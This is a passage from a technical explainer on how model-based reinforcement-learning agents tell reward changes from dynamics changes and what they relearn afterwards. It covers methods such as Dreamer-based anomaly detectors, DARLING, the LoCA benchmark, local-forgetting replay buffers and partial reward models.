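One argument for merging the signals is that rewards, like observations, carry information about the hidden state. An agent that cannot see its full state often keeps a belief state, which gives a probability to each state it might be in. The usual update uses the agent's actions and observations but ignores its rewards. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that the update should include rewards too, because they can help tell hidden states apart. On several standard problems, they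 found that including rewards could speed up planning and produce better solutions.

The price at A can be part of the hidden state. Suppose the agent knows that A's average reward is either 4 or 1, with the same noise as before, and gives the low price a probability of 1%. It then receives 1.3 on one visit and 0.8 on the next. The first reward is about 37 times as likely under the low price as under the high one, which raises the low price's probability to 27%. The second is about 164 times as likely, which raises it to 98%. The camera images are equally likely under both prices, so they don't change the belief. If the price might change again between visits, the agent can also include a small probability of a switch in each update.

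From this point of view, what looks like a pure reward change is a change in a hidden variable that affects the reward. The agent needs no separate detector, because the belief state already tracks the price. But the agent has to know the possible prices in advance or learn them. If it has only considered prices of 4 and 1, a new price of 2.6 would look more like 4, since any reward above 2.5 favours the higher price.

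In *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) study how hard it is to learn in this kind of environment. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an environment with states, actions and rewards. At the start of each episode, the environment draws one of M reward functions without telling the agent which. The dynamics are the same in every episode, so the agent can identify the reward function only from the rewards. The reward function stays fixed until the episode ends, so there is no change point within an episode.

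The 2021 paper deals with two reward functions. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Mixing MDPs with Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, extend the analysis to any number. Kwon and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the amount of experience needed is at least of the order

(SA)^Ω(√M) / ε².

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is how far the agent's policy may fall short of the best possible one. Ω means "at least a constant times" and applies here to the exponent. It is unrelated to RL-CD's weight, which uses the same symbol. The two-exit grid has 100 cells and 4 actions, so SA = 400. If the constant were 1, four reward functions would give a factor of 400², or 160,000, and sixteen would give 400⁴, or 25.6 billion. The bound concerns the hardest environments, and a grid in which only one exit's reward changes is much easier. Still, treating reward as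 an observation does not make it easy to learn a large number of hidden reward functions.

### How pixels dilute a reward error

If we treat reward as one more observation, an obvious measure of surprise is −ln p of the image and reward together at each step. With normal noise, this surprise is ½ Σ e_i² plus a constant. A 64 by 64 colour image contributes 12,288 terms to the sum, and the reward contributes one.

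Suppose the forecasts are accurate and the errors are independent. Each value then contributes half a nat on average, with a variance of ½. The image's total surprise varies from step to step with a standard deviation of

√(12,288 / 2) ≈ 78 nats.

If the reward is wrong by 10 standard deviations, the total rises by ½ × 10² = 50 nats, which is only 0.64 of the total's standard deviation. A test of the total with a 5% false alarm rate would detect this error about 16% of the time, whereas a test of the reward error alone would almost never miss it.

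The price cut at A is a shift of 3 standard deviations, so it raises the total surprise by 4.5 nats on average, or about 0.06 of the total's standard deviation. A test on the average total surprise would need about 3,300 visits to A to detect the cut 95% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate. At one visit every 20 steps, that is roughly 66,000 steps. Prediction errors in neighbouring pixels also tend to occur together, which makes the total noisier and the delay longer.

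A likelihood ratio avoids this problem if it compares the current model with a specific alternative, such as a copy that differs only in the reward at A. Both models give the image the same probability, so the 12,288 pixel terms cancel, however noisy the image is. Only the reward term remains, so the detection delay is the same as for a test on the reward alone.

The cancellation fails if the two models' image forecasts differ even slightly. Networks trained on different periods will almost always produce different forecasts, even if the images followed the same rules in both periods. Suppose the current model's image forecast is right and the alternative's is off by 0.05 standard deviations at each pixel. The alternative then loses ½ × 12,288 × 0.05², or about 15 nats, at every step, far more than the 4.5 nats it gains on each visit to A. MBCD trains separate networks for each context, so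 it could have this problem with image inputs, though Alegre and colleagues tested it only on short lists of numbers. Using one observation model for all contexts and a separate reward model for each would avoid the problem.

A detector without a specific alternative can still put the two signals on the same scale by dividing each surprise by its own standard deviation before adding them. The standard deviation is 78 nats for the image surprise and about 0.7 nats for the surprise of a single reward. With this scaling, the 10-sigma reward error raises the sum by about 50 standard deviations, and the price cut raises it by about 4.5 on an average visit. This removes most of the dilution, but an alarm still doesn't show which signal caused it. A detector with a separate alarm for each signal doesn't need a common scale.

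### The same imbalance in training

*HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar imbalance in how Dreamer learns. DreamerV2 sums the observation loss over every colour value of every pixel, while the reward loss comes from a single number. By default, the two losses have equal weights. On the paper's simulated robot tasks, the reward loss was about a hundredth of the size of the observation loss.

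To test whether this matters, they multiplied the reward loss by 10 or 100 in three tasks in which a robot arm pulls a lever, pulls a handle or hammers in a screw. The agents learned much faster. For the lever task, they also trained the agents on the same fixed store of experience. In one example where the arm failed to lift the lever, the default model predicted the wrong rewards because it had learned to associate the arm's movement with the lever's. With the reward loss multiplied by 100, the model predicted the rewards correctly. Removing the observation loss also gave poor and very variable results, because the model learned too little from rewards alone.

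HarmonyDream adjusts the weights automatically. It gives each loss L_i a learned scale σ_i and minimises the sum of

L_i / σ_i + ln(1 + σ_i).

If a loss stays near a fixed size L, the best scale brings it to 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/L)). An observation loss of 100 becomes 0.99 and a reward loss of 1 becomes 0.62, so their ratio falls from 100:1 to 1.6:1. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps very small losses from getting very large weights.

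Ma and colleagues explain why weighting outputs by their estimated noise, a common alternative, doesn't correct the imbalance. Each pixel then counts as much as the reward, so the image as a whole still counts thousands of times as much, which is also a flaw of total surprise.

The new weights raised the agent's success rate above 75% in a difficult object-pushing task and above 90% in a difficult assembly task, while plain DreamerV2 learned nothing useful in either. The method also improved DreamerV3, which compresses large values but doesn't correct for the number of pixels. The gains were small in environments with a clean view and prominent targets, such as Crafter and the standard DeepMind Control tasks.

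Ma and colleagues kept the reward functions fixed, so they did not test change detection. But their lever example suggests that when image errors dominate training, a model can mispredict rewards before anything has changed, which makes its residuals a less reliable sign of change. Better-balanced training could help. The rebalanced loss is still a poor signal to monitor, because σ for the reward grows when reward errors rise. If the errors stay high after a price cut, the larger σ gradually shrinks their contribution to the loss. A detector should use the reward surprise before this rescaling.

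## What it means when the two signals disagree

A detector with separate alarms for observations and rewards can show which prediction failed. If only the reward alarm sounds, the cause may be a change in the reward function, which seems the more obvious explanation, or a slippery floor. The two alarms narrow down the possible causes, but choosing among them takes further checks.

### Two errors from the same rollout

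Developers often discard a world model once training is over. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, instead keep DreamerV3's world model running while the agent works. At every step, the model imagines the next 16 steps, using the actions that the policy would choose along the way. Once those steps have passed in reality, the detector computes two averages:

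observation error = (1/n) × Σ |x̂ − x|

reward error = (1/n) × Σ |r̂ − r|

The sums run over the n imagined steps. Here x is an observed quantity, such as the height of a robot's torso, and x̂ is its forecast.

Their 2026 follow-up, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, uses n = 15 and averages the errors for all observed quantities into one observation error. The detector tracks a rolling mean and standard deviation for each error. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its mean, the detector reports a change and the agent starts training again, on new experience only.

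Domberg and Schildbach found this simple rule sufficient because both errors stay nearly flat in a trained agent. They give no false alarm rate. If an error followed a normal distribution, it would cross the limit by chance on about one step in 370. Their model car takes 20 steps per second, so this would happen about every 18.5 seconds on average.

Averaging over the rollout also weakens the evidence from a rare reward. In the two-exit grid, suppose again that every reward has noise with a standard deviation of 1. A 15-step window that ends at exit A has an average reward error of about 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Cutting the reward at A from 4 to 1 raises that average by 0.15, which is less than one standard deviation, so the rule would usually miss the change. The residual on the step into A alone shifts by three standard deviations.

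### Seven robot experiments

The two papers test a range of sudden changes, none of them to the reward function. The table shows how the two signals responded.

| Year | Robot and change | Observation error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Simulated walker: gravity rises by 50% | Rises with each fall | Error clearly rises |
| 2025 | Simulated arm: elbow gear ratio triples | Rises from about 0.4 to 1.0 | Error rises sharply |
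| 2025 | Simulated quadcopter: sudden push | Rises from below 0.25 to above 0.5 | Error rises slightly |
| 2025 | Real quadcopter: blow from a broomstick | Clear peak | Error falls slightly |
| 2026 | Simulated walker: gear ratio of one joint halves | Varies from run to run | Error rises and reward falls |
| 2026 | Model car: move from simulation to the lab | Surges at once | Reward falls soon after |
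| 2026 | Model car: socks on the rear wheels | Average barely moves | Reward falls by about 20% |

The arm's task is to pick up a ball and hold it at a target. Before the experimenters changed anything, the observation error peaked at about 1.5 while the arm was picking up the ball, which is higher than the 1.0 it reached after the elbow fault. A fixed threshold of 1.2 would have raised a false alarm during normal operation and missed the fault, so a detector should compare each error with its usual level at that stage of the task.

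The weakened walker shows how much the observation error can vary within one type of change. In each of ten runs, the experimenters weakened a randomly chosen joint. Sometimes the walker moved almost as well as before, and sometimes it could hardly walk. Most of the signals were approaching their old levels within 10,000 steps of retraining, or about two minutes of simulated time, but the observation error still differed between runs.

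The 2026 paper also reports a simulated test on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. After 25 million training steps, the experimenters cut the speed of three motors in one hind leg to a third. The change was detected from a large drop in reward. In nine runs the gait stabilised, after about 5,000 steps on average. In another run it never did.

The car earns reward in proportion to its forward speed and loses some when it hits the edge of the track. It took about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to the lab. The experimenters then put socks on its rear wheels to reduce their grip, and the car sometimes spun out in corners. It adapted in about 10,000 steps by driving a little more slowly. The average observation error became more variable but hardly rose, so the reward signal presumably triggered this second round of training. The forecast of the car's angular velocity (how fast it turns) had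 a large error, but this was visible only when each quantity was examined separately.

### A separate test for every situation

DARLING, the algorithm by Gerogiannis and colleagues, avoids averages over many situations. Its basic version is for environments with a limited number of states, which the agent sees directly, so its test of observations is a test of the dynamics. (A second version handles very large state spaces in which rewards and transitions have a known linear structure.)

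DARLING collects its evidence in the random probing episodes described earlier. After every step of such an episode, it takes the combination of state, action and step number and does the following:

1. It adds the reward to that combination's reward history.
2. It adds a 1 to the transition history for the state that came next, and a 0 to the transition history for every other state.
3. It runs a change test on each history that it has just extended.

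If any test raises an alarm, DARLING restarts its learning algorithm at the end of the episode and empties all the histories. The two-exit grid has 100 cells and 4 actions, so with episodes of up to 30 steps, DARLING would need 12,000 reward histories and 1.2 million transition histories.

The change test is a generalised likelihood ratio test. It tries every way to split a history of n numbers into an earlier and a later part. For a split after t numbers, it computes

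G = t × kl(m₁, m) + (n − t) × kl(m₂, m),

kl(x, y) = x ln(x / y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x) / (1 − y)).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two parts, m is the average of the whole history, and kl(x, y) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities x and y. The alarm sounds if G reaches ln(n^1.5 / δ) for any split, where δ limits the probability of a false alarm. The experiments use δ = 1/√T ≈ 0.0045, with T = 50,000 episodes.

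For the price cut at A, this example divides all rewards by 4 to bring them into the range from 0 to 1, and leaves out the noise. If the history for one way of stepping into A contains 20 rewards of 1 from before the cut, the ninth reward of 0.25 brings G to 10.7, just above the threshold of 10.5, and triggers the alarm. The transition histories show no change, because the step still leads into A.

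Even in DARLING, a reward alarm can result from a change in the dynamics, because the reward histories are sorted by state and action but not by next state. If ice makes each step carry the agent two cells, a step left from two cells to the right of A now enters A and earns 4 instead of 0. The reward history for that starting cell shifts along with the transition histories, although the reward for entering A is the same. Sorting the rewards by next state as well would remove this ambiguity, but it matters little in DARLING, which restarts everything whichever test raised the alarm.

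### DARLING's guarantee and its experiments

The guarantee concerns dynamic regret, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with one that always follows the best policy for the current rules. Apart from logarithmic factors, DARLING's regret is at most of the order

√(S × A × H³ × N × T),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps per episode, N is the number of changes and T is the number of episodes. Four times as many changes double the bound. If N stays fixed, the average loss per episode shrinks as the run gets longer. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least this order in some environment, so nothing can do much better in the worst case.

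Besides the earlier condition on what the probes can reach, the guarantee requires a learning algorithm that is close to optimal when nothing changes. Changes must also be far enough apart for DARLING to collect samples before and after each one.

The experiments covered ten environments and violated these conditions in almost every case. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes, with an average of 659 changes in the hardest setting. DARLING earned more reward than every other method tested in all ten environments.

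In four of the five environments with a limited number of states, the sudden changes affected only the rewards. In FourRoom, for example, two goals in different rooms give rewards of 1 and 0.25, and each change swaps them while the walls and the rules of movement stay the same. DARLING tests rewards and transitions separately, so the experiments could have shown whether only the reward test raises an alarm after such a change. But Gerogiannis and colleagues report only the total reward, not which test raised each alarm.

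The published settings also leave it unclear whether the tests contributed to the result. The share of episodes used for probing is

α = √(k × S × A × H) / (2 × √T × (ln T)²),

where k is 1 at the start and rises by 1 with each restart. In the environment called Combination Lock, where the rewards at the ends of two paths swap, S = 10, A = 2 and H = 5. The formula then gives one probing episode every 5,236 episodes, or ten in the whole run. After n samples, G cannot exceed n × ln 2, which is 6.9 for ten samples, but the threshold for ten samples is 8.9. If the experiments followed the formula, no alarm could have sounded there. DARLING's lead would then have to come from something else, such as the learning algorithm that it was combined with.

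### Four combinations of high and low error

The table below lists causes for each combination of errors, assuming the detector averages both errors over imagined rollouts. "Low" means within the normal range. Random noise can also push either error above its limit when nothing has changed.

| Observation error | Reward error | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Nothing changed; the change is somewhere the agent doesn't go, or in a motor it doesn't use; the change is too small, or so slow that a rolling baseline absorbs it; only the rules for ending an episode changed; the agent can't observe its rewards |
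| Low | High | The reward function changed; the dynamics changed, but the average hides it or the sensors don't show it; a small position error made the rollout miss a reward; the reward head was never accurate here; the device that measures reward is faulty |
| High | Low | The appearance changed; a sensor is noisy or faulty; the dynamics changed in a way that doesn't affect the next few rewards; something pushed the agent once; a change in reward cancels the effect of a change in dynamics; the agent can't observe its rewards |
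| High | High | The dynamics changed in a way that affects reward; both rules changed; a new appearance confuses the reward head; the observation includes the reward, for example as a score; the agent has entered an unfamiliar area |

Low reward and observation prediction errors are only weak evidence that nothing has changed. The dormant motor faults that Nguyen and Huynh study affect neither error until a new task requires the motor. A rolling baseline like the one Yang uses can also hide gradual wear, because the baseline shifts as the wear progresses.

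The socks on the car show how a change in dynamics can leave the average observation error low. Suppose the car observes 20 quantities, and their errors are independent and equally variable. If the error in angular velocity rises by 3 standard deviations, the average of all 20 rises by only 3/√20, or 0.67 of its own standard deviations. That one error would have to rise by 13.4 standard deviations to push the average past the limit of 3. Domberg and Schildbach had already found in 2025 that some changes didn't stand out from the noise in the average, though they were often clear in at least one of the separate quantities.

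Sensors can also miss a change in dynamics completely. Suppose a delivery robot's grip tightens and it starts to crush parcels, but its camera doesn't show the damage. Customers pay less for crushed parcels, as they did before. The dynamics have changed, since the parcels now end up in a different state, but the robot's only evidence is the lower reward. Without a better sensor, it can't distinguish this from a cut in the price of an intact parcel.

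When the observation error is high and the reward error is low, the problem may be in what the agent senses. A noisy camera, for example, doesn't change the rules of the environment. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer (2026) measured how a world model's surprise changes as sensor noise increases, in a driving simulator and a set of robot safety tasks, and used that surprise to help identify noise.

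Domberg and Schildbach attribute the quadcopter's opposite reward errors in simulation and reality to its distance from the next corner when it was hit. The quadcopter flies between the corners of a one-metre square and earns small rewards for approaching the next corner and a large one for passing it.

As an invented example, suppose passing a corner earns a reward of 10. In simulation the forecasts are accurate, so a push that prevents a forecast pass raises the reward error by 10/16, or about 0.6. The forecasts for the real quadcopter are less exact. If they usually place the pass one step too early, each pass counts as two mistakes and adds 20/16, or about 1.3, to the reward error. A blow that knocks the quadcopter away from the corner removes the pass from both the new forecasts and the real flight, so the reward error falls. Neither the rise in simulation nor the fall on the real quadcopter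 would be evidence that the reward function had changed.

### Narrowing down the cause

Four checks can separate many of these causes. The first two need only recorded data and a copy of the world model from before the alarm, so they should come before any new experiments. The copy is necessary because an agent that starts retraining at the alarm, as the model car does, soon changes both errors through its own learning.

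Recomputing the reward residual at the posterior state removes the error that comes from predicting the wrong state, as in the icy grid example. When the car slips in a corner, the posterior state already includes its lower speed, so an accurate reward head predicts the lower reward and the residual stays near zero. If the residual is still large, as it is after the price cut at A, a change in the reward function remains a serious possibility.

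Inspecting the observed quantities one by one makes a change in a single quantity easier to detect. With 20 quantities and a limit of 3 standard deviations for each, the probability that at least one crosses its limit by chance rises from 0.3% to about 5% per step. Raising the limit to 3.8 brings it back to 0.3%. An error in angular velocity then needs to rise by about 4 standard deviations to stand out, instead of the 13.4 needed when the errors are combined.

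The pattern of errors can also point to a cause. Domberg and Schildbach found that global changes, such as stronger gravity, tend to cause small errors in many quantities, while local faults tend to cause large errors in a few. When they tripled the arm's elbow gear ratio, the largest error was in the elbow's speed of rotation, while the wrist's showed little or no change. For images, they plotted each pixel's error as a heat map. In a moon-landing game, the map showed where the spacecraft had gone after an unexpected push.

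If an engineer already suspects a particular fault, there is a more sensitive test. Nguyen and Huynh compare the errors with the pattern that the fault should produce:

score = Σ rᵢhᵢ / √(Σ hᵢ²).

Here rᵢ is the difference between the measurement and the normal forecast for quantity i, and hᵢ is the difference the fault would cause. Suppose a fault shifts 4 of the 20 quantities by 1.5 standard deviations each. None stands out by itself. The average of all 20 signed errors shifts by only 1.3 of its own standard deviations, while the matched score shifts by 3 of its own.

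To tell a one-off disturbance from a lasting change, the agent should revisit the place and repeat the action. A single push won't happen again, and the quadcopter's observation error returned to normal once it had regained its balance. The price cut gives a similar residual on every visit. With noise of standard deviation 1, a residual of −3 or lower occurs by chance on about one visit in 740, but on both visits of a consecutive pair only about once in 550,000 pairs. The agent should also step into B to find out whether the new price applies only to A.

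Some repeat visits are more useful than others. Nguyen and Huynh choose each test movement by how much it should reduce the expected loss on future tasks, divided by its cost. The cost can include danger. Domberg and Schildbach's 2026 paper gives the example of an inspection robot with a faulty joint. If the robot kept experimenting, it could worsen the damage or harm nearby equipment, so it might do better to move to a safe place and wait for a mechanic.

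The timing of the two errors can help show what changed. When the model car moved from simulation to the lab, the observation error surged immediately and the reward fell soon after. This order fits a change in dynamics, because the car's movements change at the first step, while crashes take time to happen. After a pure reward change, the reward error changes first, and any rise in observation error comes later, once the agent has adapted.

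Timing is the weakest of these checks. At 20 steps per second, a 15-step average covers 0.75 seconds and can hide the order of events within that time, so one-step errors are better for finding the order. The order can also mislead. With the socks on, reward had clearly dropped while the average observation error was still low, even though the cause was in the dynamics.

### Studies that changed the reward function

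Domberg and Schildbach (2026) did not test their two alarms on a change in the reward function. They suggest changing the reward function in future work to teach an agent new skills in the same environment. For example, the model car could learn to drift around corners on purpose.

Other recent studies have changed rewards without testing such a detector. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) moves rewards to new places or reverses their sign, and in other tests reverses the agent's actions or observations. After the sign reversal, two versions of an agent called Disco and the standard algorithm A2C all ended with normalised scores close to 1. After the observation reversal, the Disco agents scored 0.992 and 1.000, but A2C reached only 0.326. These scores measure how well the agents recovered, not whether they could identify what had changed.

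*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change: the starting state, the observations, how the agent's chosen actions are carried out, the dynamics and the reward. Wibowo and colleagues test three standard learning algorithms in a grid world, including on a change in reward, but they always know which part they changed. They call identifying the changed part from the data "a separate inverse problem" and leave it open.

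Some tests exclude pure reward changes by definition. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), agents must report when an environment changed, and the correct answer is the first step at which the observations so far would have been impossible under the old rules. The price cut at A never produces an impossible observation, so the test would have no correct answer for it. *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does use rewards, but it measures the distance between past and present data in a combined space of actions and rewards, which doesn't separate a reward error from an observation error.

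No published study seems to have given a Dreamer-type agent an alarm for each error, changed only the reward, and reported both errors. DARLING comes closest, since it uses separate tests and includes changes in reward alone, but it doesn't record which test was triggered.

Run and Ding call changes in reward and preference "the cleanest validity test" for agents that adapt using their recent history. Such changes would also be a clean test of the two alarms, because the correct result for the observation alarm is known in advance. If the experimenters kept the model car's policy and networks fixed and doubled the penalty for hitting the edge of the track, the observation error should stay at its usual level, and any observation alarm would be false. Repeating the run with the old penalty and socks on the wheels would show how often the detector confuses the two causes.

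## What to relearn after a change in reward alone

After the reward at exit A drops, most of what the agent has learned is still correct, including where each step leads, what each cell looks like and what reward exit B gives. An agent that relearns everything discards this knowledge, while one that keeps training on all its old experience may keep going to the wrong exit. Agents of the Dreamer family have failed in both ways.

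### What stays valid

The table compares the price cut with ice that makes every step carry the agent two cells.

| Part of the agent | After the price cut | After the ice |
|---|---|---|
| Stored steps (state, action, next state) | All correct | Wrong |
| Stored rewards | Wrong for steps into A | Correct for the states reached |
| Dynamics predictor | Correct | Wrong |
| Reward head | Wrong at A | Correct |
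| Critic | Wrong in nearly every cell | Wrong in nearly every cell |
| Policy | Wrong in nearly every cell | Still right in most cells |

Correct dynamics make it cheap to re-evaluate a plan. The value of a plan is

V = Σ d(s, a) × r(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

where d(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the plan takes action a in state s. This number depends on the plan and the dynamics but not on the rewards. From the cell ten steps from A, walking to A gives d = 0.97⁹ = 0.76 for the step into the exit. Cutting the reward there by 3 lowers the plan's value by 3 × 0.76 = 2.28, from 3.04 to 0.76. The walk to B never enters A, so its value stays at 1.35. The agent can work this out without taking a single step.

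If the designers know the new reward function, they can also correct the stored rewards. A courier firm that switches from paying by the parcel to paying by the kilogram can recalculate every past payment if it recorded each parcel's weight, but often it won't have. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that agents that learn from replay store the final reward and not the quantities needed to recompute it. In that study, the weights of an added reward changed from episode to episode, and these changes disrupted learning even though the added reward was only about 5% as large as the main one. In the two-exit grid, the agent doesn't know the new reward, so it has to learn it from new visits to A.

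### Local Change Adaptation in three phases

Van Seijen and colleagues adapted their Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test, the source of the two-exit grid, from neuroscience experiments on people and animals. The test has three phases:

1. Exit A gives 4 and exit B gives 2. The agent trains on the whole environment until its learning has settled.
2. A's reward drops to 1. The agent now starts every episode behind the one-way passage near A, so it sees only the few cells around that exit.
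3. A still gives 1, but the agent can again explore the whole environment.

An agent that plans well with an accurate model should be ready to walk to B at the start of phase 3, although it has not been near B since the change. To check, the experimenters pause learning at regular intervals, start the agent roughly midway between the exits and record the fraction f of runs that reach B within a time limit. The LoCA regret is

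Σ (1 − f_i) × Δ,

where Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. If evaluations every 500 steps give 0%, 40%, 80% and then 100%, the regret is 500 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.2) = 900 steps.

The results for simple methods in the 25 by 4 grid were as follows.

| Method | LoCA regret (steps) |
|---|---|
| One-step model, full replanning after every step | 0 |
| One-step model, updates only the current cell's value | 1,720 |
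| Sarsa(λ), no model | 14,920 |
| Two-step model | 24,870 |
| Five-step model | 34,770 |
| Q-learning, no model | 39,520 |

The full planner's regret stayed at 0 even when the experimenters made its model learn ten times more slowly or added an irrelevant variable that multiplied the number of states by five. The test therefore measures how well the agent uses its model, separately from how fast it learned the model.

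The five-step model adapted badly to the change because it predicts where the agent will be in five steps if it takes a given action now and then follows its usual policy. In most of the grid, that policy was still the old one, which led to A. The same design helped when the agents learned the new task from scratch, where the five-step model had lower regret than the one-step model (34,510 steps against 42,980).

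Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, an agent that searches through imagined action sequences and had achieved record results on Atari games. They used Mountain Car, a task in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill, and put exit A at the top and exit B at the bottom, where the cart had to be almost still. MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2,240 steps, much lower than the 7,300 for the model-free Sarsa(λ) but still well above the ideal of 0, even though Mountain Car is far simpler than Atari. They also tried PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer, but could not measure its regret because it never learned the task. The goals were probably too far away for PlaNet, at 80 to 120 steps, since it had previously succeeded with sparse rewards only 10 to 15 steps away.

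### Four reasons why agents fail to adapt

Wan and colleagues found two problems with the original measure. It depends on details such as the starting positions and the time limit, and an agent can improve in phase 3 just by collecting new experience, even without a model. They therefore evaluate the agent during phase 2, from starting positions all over the environment. They count an agent as adaptive if its average return is close to the best possible in both phase 1 and phase 2.

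They trace failures to four causes:

1. The agent updates values only for the state it is in.
2. The model's predictions assume the old policy.
3. A large replay buffer keeps old rewards in the training data.
4. With a small replay buffer, a neural network forgets the places that the agent no longer visits.

They demonstrated the first two in a version of the grid where a quarter of all moves go in a random direction. Three agents with nearly the same design learned equally well in phase 1. The one that updated the value of a randomly chosen cell at each step adapted in phase 2. The one that updated only its current cell did not, because it stayed near A throughout phase 2. The third, which used a two-step model, also failed to adapt, for the same reason as the five-step model above.

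In phase 2, the two failing agents earned even less than Sarsa(λ), which has no model. Sarsa(λ) kept walking to A and received 1, while the other two mostly moved back and forth without reaching either exit. The agent that updated only its current cell probably did this because the values near A had fallen while those farther away were still high, so it approached A and then turned back. A partial correction can therefore be worse than none. Wan and colleagues believe the first cause also explains part of MuZero's regret, since MuZero updates values only for states along the paths it has taken.

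The other two causes appeared when Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on camera images. In this task, ReacherLoCA, the agent moves a two-jointed arm and earns reward for every step the tip spends on a target. The two targets are in opposite corners and have the same rewards as exits A and B, with a one-way boundary around the first target. They tested each agent with its full replay buffer, and again with a buffer they emptied at the start of each phase and refilled with 50 episodes of random movement.

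Neither agent adapted in phase 2 with either buffer. When the buffer still held the old experience, DreamerV2's reward head kept overestimating the reward at A, and both agents did poorly even in phase 3, when they could explore everywhere again. When the buffer was emptied, the reward head learned the new reward at A, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. Networks tend to lose accuracy on data they are no longer trained on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

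### How old rewards outvote new ones

The overestimate follows from how the reward head trains. Suppose a share p of the sampled visits to A come from before the cut. The head learns the average reward over these visits, which is

4p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p.

The forecast for A falls below B's reward of 2 only when p is less than one third. If the agent has 500 old visits in its buffer and samples all visits with equal probability, it needs more than 1,000 new visits to bring the forecast that low. That takes more than 20,000 steps at one visit every 20 steps. The reward test described earlier would raise an alarm after about two visits.

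DreamerV3's list of possible rewards doesn't solve this problem. Its reward head would split its probability between the bins near 4 and the bins near 1, so the average would again be 1 + 3p.

A table that the agent updates only from new experience has less trouble. With a learning rate of 0.1, its forecast for A is 1 + 3 × 0.9ⁿ after n new visits, which falls below 2 on the eleventh visit. The table also keeps B's reward, because each entry is separate. Wan and colleagues used a similar principle to build an agent called adaptive linear Dyna. It describes each state by a few features from a long list, so learning about one state hardly affects the others, and it plans from recently visited states. It came close to the best return in phase 2 of a Mountain Car test, even with random disturbances. A version with neural networks did not come close with any buffer size they tried.

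### Local forgetting

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, removed old experience only from the places where new experience arrives. An ordinary full buffer deletes its oldest entry, wherever that comes from. Their buffer, called LoFo, does the following after each step:

1. It measures how far the current state is from every state in the buffer.
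2. It finds the stored entries closer than a set distance.
3. If there are already enough of these, it deletes the oldest of them.
4. It stores the new step.

When the agent steps into A after the cut, the new entry with a reward of 1 replaces an old one with a reward of 4. The entries for B stay, because B is far away.

For images, the distance between pixels would be a poor guide, so a network f converts each state into a short list of numbers. The network trains on random movements before the main training, to minimise

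‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)²,

where s′ is a state one action away from s, the sum runs over randomly chosen states s̄, and β is a positive constant. The first term pulls neighbouring states together. The second keeps the others apart, so that the network can't simply give every state the same numbers.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues first tested the buffer on a neural version of Dyna, an agent that uses its model to make extra value updates. In both Mountain Car and a small grid world, only the agent with local forgetting reached a near-optimal return in phase 2 and stayed there. It also needed far less storage. In the grid world, it kept about 25,600 steps, compared with 1.8 million in the largest ordinary buffer. The agents with the two largest ordinary buffers did well for a while in phase 2, when most of their data about A was new and they still had old data about other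 places. Their performance declined as the old data disappeared.

The version for PlaNet and DreamerV2 keeps the stored movements and removes only the old rewards. These agents train on sequences, and deleting single steps would leave gaps. So when a state is due to leave the buffer, the agent keeps it and replaces its reward with an empty label. The reward head is then not trained on that step, but the rest of the sequence can still train the dynamics predictor. This is close to what is needed when only the reward changes, because the old movements are still correct.

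With this buffer, DreamerV2's forecast for target A fell to about 1 by the end of phase 2, and the agent reached a near-optimal return. With a large ordinary buffer, the forecast was about 2.5, the value the formula above gives if half the sampled rewards are old. With a small ordinary buffer, the forecast for A was accurate, but the model no longer predicted B's reward correctly. With local forgetting, PlaNet also adapted, and so did DreamerV2 in a harder task where the targets moved between episodes.

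The method doesn't need to detect a change, because it continually replaces old experience. But it relies on early random movement to learn which states are close together, and this may not work in a large environment. A change in dynamics could also alter the distances, for example if a new wall separates two neighbouring cells. In ReacherLoCA the agent needs only about 25 actions to reach a target, so longer tasks may need better planning as well as a better buffer.

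### Retraining one reward head

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the world model several reward heads, each for a different part of the environment. From early random experience, the agent groups states with similar rewards. In every run it found three groups: the states around A, those around B, and everything else. A classifier learns which combinations of state and reward are normal, with made-up rewards as examples of abnormal ones. When it flags a reward as abnormal, the agent:

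1. finds the group that the state belongs to,
2. clears the list of stored experience for that group,
3. freezes the encoder, the dynamics, the image decoder and the head that predicts episode endings, and
4. retrains only that group's reward head, while it updates its values with forecasts from all the heads.

Here the reward alarm determines what the agent relearns. PlaNet and Dreamer agents with these heads adapted much faster than those with local forgetting, and used about as much memory and time as the ordinary versions. By the end of phase 2, Dreamer's forecasts were about 1 for A and 2 for B. An earlier design with three complete models took three times as much memory and time in the Dyna tests.

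The alarm might miss a change if the new reward value also occurred in the early data, because its examples of abnormal rewards only use values that didn't. For example, if A's reward dropped from 4 to 2, the classifier might not flag it because B already gave a reward of 2.

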